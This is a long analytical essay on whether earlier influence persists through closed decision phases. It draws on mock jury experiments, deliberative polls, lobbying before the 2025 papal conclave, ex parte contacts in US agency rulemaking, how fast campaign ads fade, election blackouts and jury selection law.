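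This is an example of group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gives two main explanations. People want other members to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they learn where the others stand. A group that leans one way also produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons for what they already thought and few reasons against it.

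Majority voting can strengthen a bias even if nobody is persuaded. In the average experiment described earlier, 58% of people who had read hostile news would convict, compared with 42% of those who had not. Suppose that juries of five adopt the view that most of their members held at the start. About 65% of the juries exposed to the news would then convict, compared with 35% of the others. The news would therefore raise the conviction rate by nearly 30 percentage points among juries, compared with 16 among individual jurors.

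Sunstein cites a finding that the verdict jurors favour before deliberation predicts the final one in 90% of cases in which the jury agrees, and treats this as strong evidence that real juries polarize. The finding is weaker support than it looks, because clear trial evidence would also give most jurors the same opinion before they began talking and no reason to change it afterwards.

### The leniency shift

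By contrast, students who had read the articles about the babysitter became less likely to vote guilty after discussion, on both uniform and mixed juries. Their final verdicts did not differ significantly from those of students who had read nothing about the case. Discussion seems to have corrected the influence of these articles, as courts expect it to.

Ruva and Coy attribute the change to the leniency shift, the tendency of jurors to become less willing to convict after deliberating. In *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* (1988), MacCoun and Kerr tested why this happens. They formed groups of four in which two members favoured conviction and two favoured acquittal. Some groups applied the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, while others decided which side had the stronger evidence, as in most civil cases. The members who favoured acquittal won more often under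 the criminal standard, but not under the civil one. People who wrote arguments for both verdicts by themselves did not become more lenient, so the shift depended on discussion as well as the standard of proof.

Some studies of real juries had found no leniency shift, or the reverse. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, reanalysed three of them after correcting what they considered a bias in how the data were coded. They found a shift towards leniency that was weaker than in mock juries, perhaps because the evidence in real trials is usually less evenly balanced.

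The leniency shift can offset news that hurts a defendant, but it adds to the effect of news that helps the defendant. It also depends on the rule in criminal trials that favours acquittal when jurors are in doubt. Citizens' assemblies and conclaves have no similar rule.

Even for the babysitter, the correction was incomplete. Students who had read the incriminating articles and deliberated only with one another were more biased in rating how credible she and the parents were than those on mixed juries who had read the articles. Six of their sixteen juries (38%) convicted. With so few juries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 61%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between these juries and those that had read nothing.

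The University of South Florida said the study showed that media coverage is more likely to sway jurors towards acquittal than conviction. The better evidence for this is that only the juries whose members had all read about the parents showed a bias in their joint verdicts. Comparing 100% acquittals with 38% convictions does not establish it, because juries that had read nothing would often have acquitted too. The trial evidence left room for doubt, and Cummings's real retrial ended in an acquittal in 1994.

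### How bias spreads on mixed juries

Mixed juries give people who missed the news a chance to correct those who saw it, but the people who saw it can also influence the others. Students who had read nothing about the Cummings case voted not guilty 81% of the time after deliberating with people who had read articles about the parents. Ruva and Coy concluded that the readers had passed on their bias. They suggest that these articles were persuasive because they offered another explanation of the boy's death and someone else to blame. The incriminating articles did not have the same effect on fellow jurors.

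An earlier experiment by Ruva and Guenther (2017) found that hostility to a defendant can also spread. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* describes the experiment, in which 126 mock juries considered the case of a woman accused of murdering her husband. Jurors who had read nothing about her became more inclined to find her guilty if they deliberated with jurors who had read hostile news. These mixed juries reached similar conclusions to juries whose members had all read it.

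Mixing juries also helped in that experiment. Among people who had read negative news about the husband, 74% voted not guilty before discussion. Afterwards, 84% of those on uniform juries and 64% of those on mixed juries did so. But discussion had little effect on how members interpreted the evidence, and it did not reduce how often they mistook news for testimony.

*Behind closed doors* (2011) analysed recordings of 30 deliberations. Jurors who had read hostile news often presented ambiguous facts as support for the prosecution. They also mentioned the news despite instructions not to, and the others rarely corrected them. *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?* (Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady, 2022) studied 63 deliberations and found that slanted discussion of the evidence accounted for the spread of hostility to the defendant. A juror who never saw the news can therefore be influenced by it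 through another juror's account of the testimony. Telling jurors not to mention the news would not prevent this, because they are supposed to discuss the testimony.

Experiments in which every juror reads the same articles may exaggerate the effect of publicity on ordinary trials, where some jurors have followed the case and others have not. Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects*, compared the two kinds of jury and concluded that this difference appeared to explain their own mixed results. The objection is weaker for notorious cases, where nearly everyone may have seen the same coverage.

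The Cummings experiment was also much shorter than a real trial. The film lasted 21 minutes, including about 15 minutes of testimony, and the juries had 25 minutes to deliberate. In four of the six combinations, two to four juries failed to agree. Longer deliberation would probably have produced more verdicts and might have corrected more mistakes. In the shadow-jury study, ten weeks of testimony did not remove the influence of publicity, but the participants filled in questionnaires rather than deliberating. None of these experiments combined a long trial with long deliberation.

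### Deliberative polls

Some organisers design discussions to avoid the problems found on mock juries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one such design, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give the participants briefing papers that a committee of people with opposing views has checked for accuracy and balance. The participants discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same survey in confidence. They do not have to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to agree. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions.

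In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a poll of this kind, called America in One Room, over a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. They discussed 47 proposals in groups of about thirteen. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals at the start, and by the end they had moved significantly closer on 20 of those. Republican opinion shifted by about 40 percentage points on some of the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democratic opinion shifted as much on some ambitious proposals for redistribution. Opinion in the control group of 844 people hardly changed.

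Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants again the following July. The table shows their average positions on the 26 divisive proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
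| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Most of the change in opinion had disappeared by July, except on health. About 29% of the shift on immigration remained after ten months, which implies a half-life of five to six months if it faded at a steady rate. The true half-life may be shorter, because the lasting effect on opinions appeared to vanish once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group. But participants voted differently from the control group a year later, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

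The researchers attribute the reversal to fading memories and people's return to their usual friends and media. The reversal matters little if an assembly makes its recommendation at the end of the weekend. But it suggests that discussion can outweigh earlier influence for a time without removing the sources of that influence, which participants encounter again when they go home. A panel that meets on separate weekends over several months would be exposed to those sources between meetings.

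The briefing papers alone probably did not produce the shifts. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to help when groups are diverse and the material is balanced, even though it spread bias on some mock juries.

Sunstein was more cautious about what such polls had achieved. In a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Group polarization would have increased that majority, and Sunstein thought the balanced materials were probably why it shrank. But in another poll, support for stronger legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%, which is what polarization would produce. The participants may also simply have heard good arguments for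 the policy. Nobody had randomly assigned the participants' earlier influences, the way experimenters do with mock jurors, so these changes in opinion do not show whether deliberation corrected an earlier bias or introduced a new one.

### What determines whether a closed phase helps

The effect of discussion depends partly on how much the members' earlier influences differ. Like-minded groups tend to strengthen the opinions they started with. Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals favoured a climate treaty more strongly after discussion, while conservatives went from slight to strong opposition. In Dallas, mixed groups moved closer together. Random selection produces a mixed group only if the population itself is mixed. If nearly everyone in a country has absorbed the same message, a random sample will resemble the juries on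 which everyone had read about the parents.

New evidence must also address what people absorbed earlier. In the invented arson case, a bank manager could testify that the restaurant owner had no debts. If no witness mentions the debts, even a long trial leaves the newspaper report unchallenged. The evidence must also be balanced, because a panel that hears only one side may replace its earlier bias with a new one.

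Values are harder to correct with evidence than factual beliefs, because no witness can show that a juror is wrong to care more about punishment than mercy. An experiment by Vinokur and Burnstein, described in Sunstein's 1999 paper, offers some support for this distinction. They formed groups of six, with three people on each side of a question. Discussion brought the two sides closest on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least close on prominent public questions, such as capital punishment. But Sunstein's explanation is that people have usually already heard the arguments on familiar questions. If so, people who have heard only one side for years could still change their minds about a question of value when they hear the other.

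The large shifts on immigration in Dallas show that opinions on a familiar and divisive subject can change. The survey asked about policies, so the shifts are not evidence that people's values changed. Someone can stop supporting a policy without changing their values if they learn that it would cost more or achieve less than they expected.

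## Lobbying and campaigning before the closed phase

The mock jurors in these experiments read what the researchers gave them. Outside the laboratory, people who want to sway a decision choose when to approach those who will make it, and a closed phase gives them a reason to do so earlier. Much early lobbying would happen even without a closed phase, so to show that closure moved lobbying earlier, a researcher would have to find more early contact where the later stage is closed than where it is open. Early influence is easy to find in the 2025 papal election, American rulemaking and election campaigns, but its cause is much harder to establish.

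### The weeks before the 2025 conclave

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. The next day, 60 cardinals met inside the Vatican and swore an oath, according to Global Sisters Report (2025), a Catholic news site. This was the first of the general congregations, the meetings cardinals hold before they elect a pope. By the third, on 25 April, attendance had grown to 149.

Under John Paul II's constitution on papal elections, the cardinals use these meetings to arrange the funeral, approve expenses, assign bedrooms by lot and fix the day on which voting will begin. They also choose two clergymen to give talks on the problems of the Church and the choice of a pope. Any cardinal may raise problems and make suggestions, and in 2025 the cardinals had given nearly 70 speeches by about the end of the first week. The National Catholic Reporter (2025) recounted that on 5 May the dean of the cardinals held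 two sessions in one day, which had never happened before, so that everyone who had asked to speak could do so. The last session was on the morning of 6 May, the day before voting began.

Outsiders know about the speeches only from official summaries and leaks. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinals' deliberations end as conclave and discernment begins* (2025) reports that many early speakers apparently criticised Francis and his reforms, while later ones supported his efforts to share decisions more widely in the Church. John Thavis, a longtime Vatican journalist, told Global Sisters Report that the meetings allow cardinals to identify candidates and "to some degree, lobby for their favorites". Thavis said this mattered more than usual in 2025 because Francis had appointed cardinals from distant places whom the others did not know. About 80% of the voters had never been in a conclave.

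Cardinals speak more bluntly over private meals. In *Pre-conclave*, Loria (2025) quotes John L. Allen Jr., editor of the Catholic news outlet Crux, who said they ask one another directly what they think of possible candidates. Some eat at restaurants near the Vatican, but many prefer colleagues' apartments or the headquarters of religious orders. Loria traces the rise of Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI in 2005, to a group of cardinals who met at one of these restaurants.

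Under church law, nobody may make plans for the election of a pope's successor or promise votes while he is alive without consulting him. Once he has died, the cardinals may exchange views, but they may not commit themselves to a candidate or agree on what any of them would do if elected. They must keep their discussions about the election secret. The ban on talking to outsiders starts only when the election does, so for about two weeks cardinals may discuss the succession while outsiders can still reach them. Some of the activity in those weeks therefore happens because a rule discourages earlier planning, and it would happen even if nobody locked the cardinals in afterwards.

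Of the 252 cardinals, 117 were too old to vote in 2025, but they could attend the general congregations. Loria describes these meetings as their only chance to say what they think the Church needs. They are the clearest candidates for displacement, since they can only persuade the electors before the conclave. But an age limit keeps them out, not the isolation of the voters. Paul VI introduced that limit, so a historian could compare how active the oldest cardinals were in these meetings before and after his change, if the secrecy of the meetings allowed it.

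Having a chance to speak did not guarantee influence. The Honduran cardinal Óscar Rodríguez Maradiaga was no longer an elector in 2025. According to the Italian newspaper *il Fatto Quotidiano*, as relayed by the National Catholic Reporter, he had played a decisive part in Francis's election in 2013. The newspaper reported that he watched Francis's former supporters turn against the late pope's record, called them "turncoats" and flew home before the vote.

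### Donors and campaigners in Rome

Wealthy American Catholics also met cardinals during these weeks, as Fraga (2025) describes in *US conservative Catholics wine and dine cardinals ahead of conclave*. On 29 April, Jim Perry, a Chicago financier, hosted a dinner at a Roman basilica that he was raising money to restore. The next day, Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York, one of the electors, spoke at a hotel gathering of the Papal Foundation, an American charity that had distributed $14.7 million the previous year. The guests heard that the foundation hoped to increase its grants to $30 million a year. On 4 May, the co-founder of the Napa Institute, which promotes conservative values in the American Church, attended a dinner at a pontifical university.

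An unnamed member of the Papal Foundation told *The Times* of London that the guests at the hotel could give the Church a billion if it had "the right pope". The remark suggests that at least one donor linked future gifts to who was elected. But Fraga does not report that anyone recommended a candidate to an elector or offered money for a vote.

The timing of these events is evidence against displacement. Fraga explains that American donors hold a week of fundraising events in Rome every year after Easter, and that in 2025 it happened to coincide with the mourning for Francis. The donors would have held the events even if no pope had died. But the coincidence gave them access to cardinals who were about to vote, so the events could still have influenced those cardinals before the conclave.

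John Paul II's rules may forbid some of what a donor could attempt. He meant his ban on conveying a government's veto to include any suggestion by which an individual or group might try to influence the election. On a broad reading, an elector who passed on a donor's choice of candidate would break the rule and face excommunication. The Church would probably struggle to enforce the rule at a private dinner.

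Other groups openly tried to influence the election. Winfield (2025), in *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity*, reports that young Catholics published a letter to the cardinals and survivors of clergy abuse warned the cardinals that they would hold them accountable for choosing a pope who failed to act. Conservative Catholic media gave cardinals a glossy book assessing the contenders. Campaigners for women's ordination released pink smoke over the Vatican.

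These groups had good reason to act before the doors closed, but they also had other reasons to choose those weeks. They had no election to influence until Francis died, and the world's press was in Rome to cover the vote. If the cardinals had voted without being isolated, the campaigners would probably have done the same things and then continued through the voting. If so, the lock-in cut their campaign short without moving any of it earlier.

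### What the cardinals took into the conclave

Before the 2025 papal conclave, some electors spent two weeks listening to speeches and discussing candidates over dinner. On 7 May, all 133 electors gave up their phones, and the Vatican jammed communications around them. They elected Robert Prevost the next day.

Two days before the conclave, the National Catholic Reporter relayed Italian and Spanish-language reports that Prevost's chances were rising. His support may therefore have grown during the discussions before the lock-in. But the same article mentioned several other contenders, and Winfield did not list Prevost among her three favourites on the day voting began. Nobody outside the conclave knows how each elector meant to vote on 6 May or whether a conversation changed his mind. The reports are evidence of who had access to the cardinals, but they do not establish any effect on votes.

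In 2013, Cardinal Jorge Mario Bergoglio of Buenos Aires, the future Pope Francis, gave a four-minute speech at one of the general congregations. He told the cardinals that a Church that does not go out to others becomes "self-referential" and falls sick. Thavis says the speech impressed many of them and secured his election. Global Sisters Report retells the story as part of the lore around Francis.

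People remember the speech because Bergoglio won, and they may have forgotten equally impressive speeches by cardinals who lost. Maradiaga's reportedly decisive contribution is another explanation for the victory, and both could be partly true. Even if the speech decided the election, Bergoglio was an elector addressing other electors, and he could have said the same things during the conclave. The speech would then be an example of early influence that lasted, but not of displaced lobbying.

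### How a court closed the later stages of rulemaking

American rulemaking is better documented. A federal agency usually begins by gathering information and drafting a proposal, which can take years. Sometimes it first publishes an advance notice, in which it describes what it is considering and asks questions. It then publishes the proposed rule and invites anyone to comment. After reading the comments, it issues a final rule with the force of law, which people may challenge in court.

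In 1975, the FCC restricted the films and sports that cable companies could show for an extra fee because it feared that pay television would outbid free channels for popular programmes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided fifteen legal challenges together in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

The judges learned that people on different sides of the dispute had privately discussed the rules with commissioners and their staff, some even after the public record was supposed to be closed. The court ordered the FCC to list these contacts. The agency filed more than 60 pages naming virtually every party to the case, including Henry Geller, who had complained about such contacts while making them himself.

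Geller's brief describes how lobbyists can act when the last stage is open. He wrote that news of the commissioners' tentative plans leaked after each closed meeting, and that industry representatives then rushed to see the commissioners. When the commission seemed ready to relax its rules on recent films, the broadcaster ABC approached key members of Congress, who successfully pressed the commission not to. The judges quoted this account as an illustration, but they could not establish what people had said in most of the meetings.

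The judges concluded that the elaborate public debate might have been "a sham and a fiction". They held that officials involved in a rule must avoid private contacts about it from the time the proposal is published until the final decision. If one occurs anyway, the officials must put a written account of its substance in a public file. The judges struck down the cable rules for other reasons, including a lack of evidence that pay television threatened free channels.

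The decision left the earlier stage largely open. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, quotes the court as saying that officials generally do not have to record communications they receive before the formal notice. The same court later narrowed its decision, but *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, by Yackee, explains that court rulings led many departments to largely block private lobbying after a proposal. Some, such as the Department of Transportation, instead require officials to put a summary in the public record. Lobbyists who want to speak privately therefore have a reason to do so before the proposal appears.

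### How often early contact succeeds

Yackee studied 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies, all of which began with an advance notice. Her team sampled 230 people and organisations that had commented on those notices and interviewed 133 by telephone. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 said they had communicated with officials outside their written comments. About half of the 49 thought this contact had a moderate to large effect on the rule. Most had met officials in person.

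Researchers measured success by comparing each advance notice with the proposal that followed, or with the announcement that the agency had dropped the idea, rather than relying on participants' own impressions. They recorded whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation and whether each participant had wanted a move in that direction. Participants who had contacted officials privately had an estimated 82% chance of getting the change they wanted, compared with 58% for those who had not. In the odds model, private contact was associated with odds of success about 3.4 times as high.

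The difference remained when Yackee controlled for the importance and complexity of the rule, the participants' other lobbying methods and several of their personal characteristics. It also appeared larger for rules that agencies withdrew (about 41 percentage points) than for those they completed (about 18). Early lobbying may therefore be especially useful for stopping a rule before the public has seen a proposal. The result for withdrawn rules is based on 41 participants and seven rules, and Yackee calls it only suggestive.

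Private contact may not have caused all of the difference. Agencies may call people they already agree with, and lobbyists may ask for a meeting only when they have a reasonable chance of success. Most matches were between participants who wanted less regulation and agencies that moved that way, and some of those agencies may have done so because of cost or a new administration. The measure also counts a small concession and a complete reversal as equal successes. The interview question, as Yackee prints it, referred to communications "about this rule" without specifying the stage, so some people may have been remembering later conversations.

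More of the people who made private contact came from government bodies (39%) than from businesses (31%). Most of the government bodies were state transport departments. The remaining contacts included public interest groups, academics, unions and private citizens. Government participants also rated their own influence highest. State officials who will have to carry out a rule can tell a federal agency about problems its staff had not foreseen, so a successful early contact may have improved the rule.

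### Who reaches the Environmental Protection Agency first

The balance was very different in the 90 rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants. Law students used the agency's index of documents for each rule to count the agency's contacts with outside groups.

The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts per rule before it published a proposal. Informal contacts, such as letters, calls and meetings, averaged 84 from industry, nine from state regulators and 0.7 from public interest groups. Industry also averaged 86 written exchanges with the agency linked to formal requests for information. The agency did not have to record early contacts, so the true numbers may be higher. Former EPA employees told the researchers that staff who recorded these contacts did not favour one kind of group over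 another when doing so.

These counts do not measure influence. Wagner and colleagues could not compare the proposals with what the EPA would have written on its own, because outside groups were often involved before there was a first draft. They measured only the changes made between the proposed and final rules, the period when groups submit formal comments. Industry sent 81% of those comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the EPA then made, 83% weakened the rule in some way.

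The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. But the researchers usually could not tell who had made a request, so they assumed that industry wanted weaker rules and public interest groups wanted stronger ones. They also could not reliably distinguish large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about the changes that favoured public interest groups.

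Their article quotes a corporate official who described leading a nine-month effort to write a regulation for the company's own industry. The company gave the EPA the resulting 300-page document, with technical data, before the agency had really begun its own work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". That is a lobbyist's assessment of their own success, but few public interest groups would have had the resources to attempt the same thing.

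### Whether the court's decision moved lobbying earlier

Neither study compares early contact before and after *Home Box Office*. The rules Yackee studied began in 1999 or later, and the EPA issued those in the other study between 1994 and 2009, when officials already had reasons to avoid private contact after a proposal. Given those incentives, it is plausible that the court's restrictions shifted contact earlier, but there might have been 178 early contacts per rule even if the court had never restricted later ones.

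Agencies have their own strong reasons to talk to companies early. The law required the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, and companies had most of the information about how those plants worked. Before the EPA published its proposals, about half of industry's recorded contacts with the agency related to the agency's own requests for information. In 2011, President Obama asked agencies to seek the views of affected people before publishing proposals.

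Courts also give agencies a reason to settle rules early. If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, judges may find that the public had no fair chance to comment on it, and the agency may have to start again. Wagner and colleagues argue that agencies therefore try to have the rule almost finished when they propose it. A lobbyist who wanted a major change would still have to ask for it early, even if officials could meet lobbyists freely throughout.

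The same pressure from the courts helps preserve early influence. Once a suggestion is in the proposal, it does not fade as a memory would, and an agency that wants to remove it may have to invite comments again.

Some lobbying may instead shift to after the closed phase. The *Home Box Office* restriction ended with the final decision, and companies and campaigners can then sue or ask the agency to reconsider. Settlement talks take place in private. The EPA revised 70% of the rules in the study at least once after they were final, usually without inviting comments. The researchers could seldom tell who had prompted a revision, and industry and public interest groups filed nearly equal numbers of petitions and lawsuits.

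Researchers might settle whether the court moved lobbying earlier by counting contacts in the files of rules that agencies drafted before and after 1977, if the early files are complete enough. They could also compare departments that restrict contact after a proposal with similar ones that do not. If the court did move lobbying earlier, contacts before the proposal should have risen most in the departments that enforced the restriction most strictly.

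### Election silence and early voting

Voters have no draft that preserves the influences of months earlier, so a campaign's effect depends more on what they remember and still believe. A campaign blackout lasts about a day in most European countries, which gives that effect little time to fade. People who vote early do so before the blackout begins, so someone who posts a ballot ten days before polling day may have seen a campaign advertisement that morning.

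Suppose that advertising shifts the vote in an election by 4 percentage points while it is running, and that half of this effect disappears every two days. If advertising stops one day before the polls open, the effect falls to about 2.8 points by polling day. But if half of the voters cast their ballots early, while advertising is still running, the average effect is about 3.4 points, so the one-day silence removes only about a seventh of it.

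Lawmakers could start the campaign silence before early voting begins, but it might then have to last for weeks. Candidates could not answer new accusations or respond to events, and voters would lose useful information as well as propaganda.

### How quickly advertising fades

In 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to test how long the effect of its advertising lasted (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertisements for the experiment. The researchers randomly chose when television advertising would start in each media market and how much would run, then tracked public opinion through brief telephone interviews.

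Perry's standing was on average 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. One week later the estimated effect was −0.17 points, practically zero. The summary puts the cost of the heaviest advertising at about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but those voters had changed their minds back before the March primary.

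The campaign did not choose the order, so the rise and fall are unlikely to reflect a tendency to advertise where Perry was already gaining support. If as much as half a point of the effect had remained after a week, the effect's half-life would have been just over two days. At that rate, a week without advertising before an election would remove about nine tenths of the effect of earlier advertising.

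Kalla and Broockman, two political scientists who study persuasion, warn campaigns that voters have often forgotten early attempts to persuade them by the time they vote. A campaign whose polling shows success months before an election may therefore have gained very little. This is good evidence against the general claim that isolation leaves earlier influence in place, and against the idea that early campaigning can get around a blackout.

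The effects of some messages last for days or weeks. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, most of the effect of advertising disappeared quickly, but some lasted at least six weeks. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* combines 18 experiments in which people read or saw something during a survey and answered questions again later. After ten days, the effects were on average about half their original size.

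Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found more durable effects. They asked people to read one of five opinion articles and measured their views on the policy it discussed. Readers' views moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Their views on other subjects hardly changed.

The op-ed experiments concerned policies, while the Texas experiment concerned support for a politician most voters already knew. Voters may remember a new argument about a policy, but a favourable advertisement about a familiar governor may give them little to remember. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* similarly proposes that the effects of messages that supply new information should last longer than those of messages that merely bring something to mind. The op-ed participants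 were also volunteers who had agreed to read an article. Viewers of a television advertisement may barely notice it, and rival campaigns are trying to change their minds again.

### How long a silence would have to be

The table shows how much of an effect would remain on polling day after silences of different lengths. A half-life of two days is close to the Texas estimate, and ten days matches the average of the survey experiments. Sixty days illustrates a much more durable influence.

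| Half-life of the influence | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 71% | 9% | Almost none |
| 10 days | 93% | 62% | 14% |
| 60 days | 99% | 92% | 72% |

A one-day blackout leaves most of the effect in every row. A week is long enough for the effect of advertising like Perry's to fade, but not for that of the average message in the survey experiments.

Parts of one campaign's effect may also fade at different rates. Suppose that four fifths of the effect has a half-life of two days and the rest a half-life of sixty. A week of silence would reduce the total to about a quarter. Three more weeks would reduce it only to about a seventh, because almost all that remained by then would be the durable part. The first days of silence would therefore reduce the effect most, and extending the silence would soon add little.

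People usually see a campaign's message many times. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tests the view, generally accepted among researchers and pundits, that the effects of partisan media accumulate with repeated exposure. If each daily advertisement adds one unit of influence with a half-life of two days, the total levels off at about 3.4 units. A week of silence would still remove 91% of that. Repetition would weaken the case for silence only if it also made the influence last longer, for example by turning a passing impression into a settled opinion.

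### What voters return to

When the effect of the advertisements wore off in Texas, voters' opinion of Perry returned to roughly what it would have been without the advertising. They had formed that opinion earlier, from his record in office, their party loyalties, previous campaigns and the people around them. The experiment could not measure those influences, because they were present in markets with and without the advertising. A silence long enough for last week's persuasion to wear off may therefore still leave voters relying on influences that are years old.

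A blackout should remove the advantage of a campaign that gains only from a final burst of advertising. It offers less protection against someone who has shaped voters' opinions over a long period, and may even help that person by silencing opponents at the end. The Texas result is strong evidence that the effects of a few weeks of advertising fade quickly, but it doesn't measure how quickly beliefs formed over years fade.

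A long blackout might also change how campaigns spend their money. If an advertisement loses 91% of its effect during a week of silence, a campaign could switch to messages that last longer, such as detailed policy arguments or damaging facts about an opponent. Kalla and Broockman describe a case from the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, in which Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group to identify voters who supported abortion rights. The group sent these voters a mailing saying that the incumbent opposed abortion rights, and it changed how people voted. Kalla and Broockman caution that few campaigns could repeat this, since it depended on finding many voters who disagreed with a candidate they would otherwise have supported.

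None of these experiments tested a blackout, so they can't show whether one makes campaigns advertise earlier. Campaigns have other reasons to start early, including early voting, fundraising and the need to make a new candidate known. Researchers could compare daily advertising spending in similar elections with and without a blackout. If campaigns respond to the blackout, spending should rise more just before it begins than on the same days in elections without one.

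## How well court remedies deal with influence already absorbed

Courts can choose their jurors, but nobody chooses the voters in an election, so a blackout can only give earlier influence time to fade. Through voir dire, courts try to find people whose prior factor in the odds model is already close to 1. Judges also ask jurors to set their opinions aside, but the evidence that this works is much weaker.

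### How voir dire works

The court summons more people than the jury needs. The judge may first send them a written questionnaire about their backgrounds, experiences and views. Judicature, a journal for judges published at Duke University, quotes a federal judge who wrote that courts generally reserve extra questionnaires for sensitive, personal or controversial cases.

Questioning in the courtroom comes next, and it varies widely. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes the two extremes. In a limited voir dire, the judge asks the whole group a few yes-or-no questions, including whether they can be impartial, and people answer by raising their hands. In an expansive one, the judge and the lawyers have read the questionnaires, ask open questions and may speak to each person out of the others' hearing. Most states let the judge decide whether the lawyers may ask any questions.

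A lawyer who thinks an answer reveals bias can challenge the person for cause, which means asking the judge to remove them for a stated reason. Lawyers can make any number of these challenges. In two counties that the criminologist Jacinta Gau studied, judges removed for cause a third of the people questioned in criminal cases. About two thirds of those removals were for partiality, and most of the others were for financial hardship.

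Before ruling, the judge may try rehabilitation, which means questioning a juror who has admitted bias until the juror promises to set it aside. The questions often appeal to duty. Rose and Diamond (2008), in *Judging Bias*, give the example "So, you are saying you cannot do your duty in this case?" A juror who then promises to be fair can usually stay.

Each side may also use a limited number of peremptory strikes, which remove prospective jurors without a stated reason. In felony cases without the death penalty, the number ranges from none in Arizona to twenty a side in New Jersey. Strikes let lawyers remove someone they distrust even after a judge has accepted that person's promise to be impartial. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, argues that lawyers should have more strikes for this reason.

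Lawyers want jurors who will favour their client, but they often have little information to judge by. Diamond and Hans describe an experiment in which practising lawyers played the prosecutor in a case with a Black defendant. They had to strike either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an executive who distrusted forensic evidence. 79% struck the journalist when a photograph showed him as Black, compared with 43% when it showed him as white. The Constitution forbids strikes based on race, and the participants rarely gave race as their reason.

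### What the law asks of a juror

American law allows jurors to know about a case before trial. In *Irvin v. Dowd*, the Indiana murder case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a juror need only be able to lay aside an opinion and decide on the evidence presented in court. The justices reasoned that an important case will interest almost everyone nearby, so a stricter rule would be impossible to meet. They also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall's 1807 distinction between light impressions, which will probably yield to testimony, and strong ones, which close the mind against it.

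The justices nevertheless overturned Irvin's conviction. The trial judge had called 430 people and excused 268 because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Almost 90% of those asked at least suspected he was guilty. All the jurors who served said they could be impartial, including the eight who thought he had done it. The Court accepted that they were sincere but gave their promises little weight, partly because people feel pressure to say they are fair in front of others.

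Thirty years later, the justices considered how closely a judge must question jurors who have seen the news. Dawud Mu'Min, a Virginia prisoner serving a sentence for murder, had slipped away from a work detail and killed a shop owner. Newspapers reported the earlier murder, that he had been denied parole six times, and indications that he had confessed. Of 26 prospective jurors, 16 had heard about the case. The trial judge asked whether they could keep an open mind but refused to ask what they had read. One said he could not be impartial, and the judge dismissed him. Eight of the twelve jurors who convicted Mu'Min had heard about the case, and none of them said they had formed an opinion.

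In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority agreed that asking jurors what they had read or heard might help, but held that the Constitution requires such questions only if a trial would be fundamentally unfair without them. They worried that jurors questioned in small groups would tell one another what they had read. They also pointed out that, whatever the judge asks, the judge must still decide whether to believe the juror. But a judge who knows that a juror has read about a confession has a better basis for that decision than one who knows only that the juror has heard something.

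Courts presume prejudice, and overturn a conviction without examining the jurors' answers, only in extreme cases. In the leading example, a Louisiana television station broadcast a prisoner's filmed confession three times shortly before his trial, in a parish of 150,000 people. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the former chief executive of Enron argued that Houston was too hostile to try him after the energy company's collapse. The majority disagreed because the Houston area had more than 4.5 million people eligible for jury service, the coverage contained no confession, and more than four years had passed since the bankruptcy. They gave particular weight to the fact that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts.

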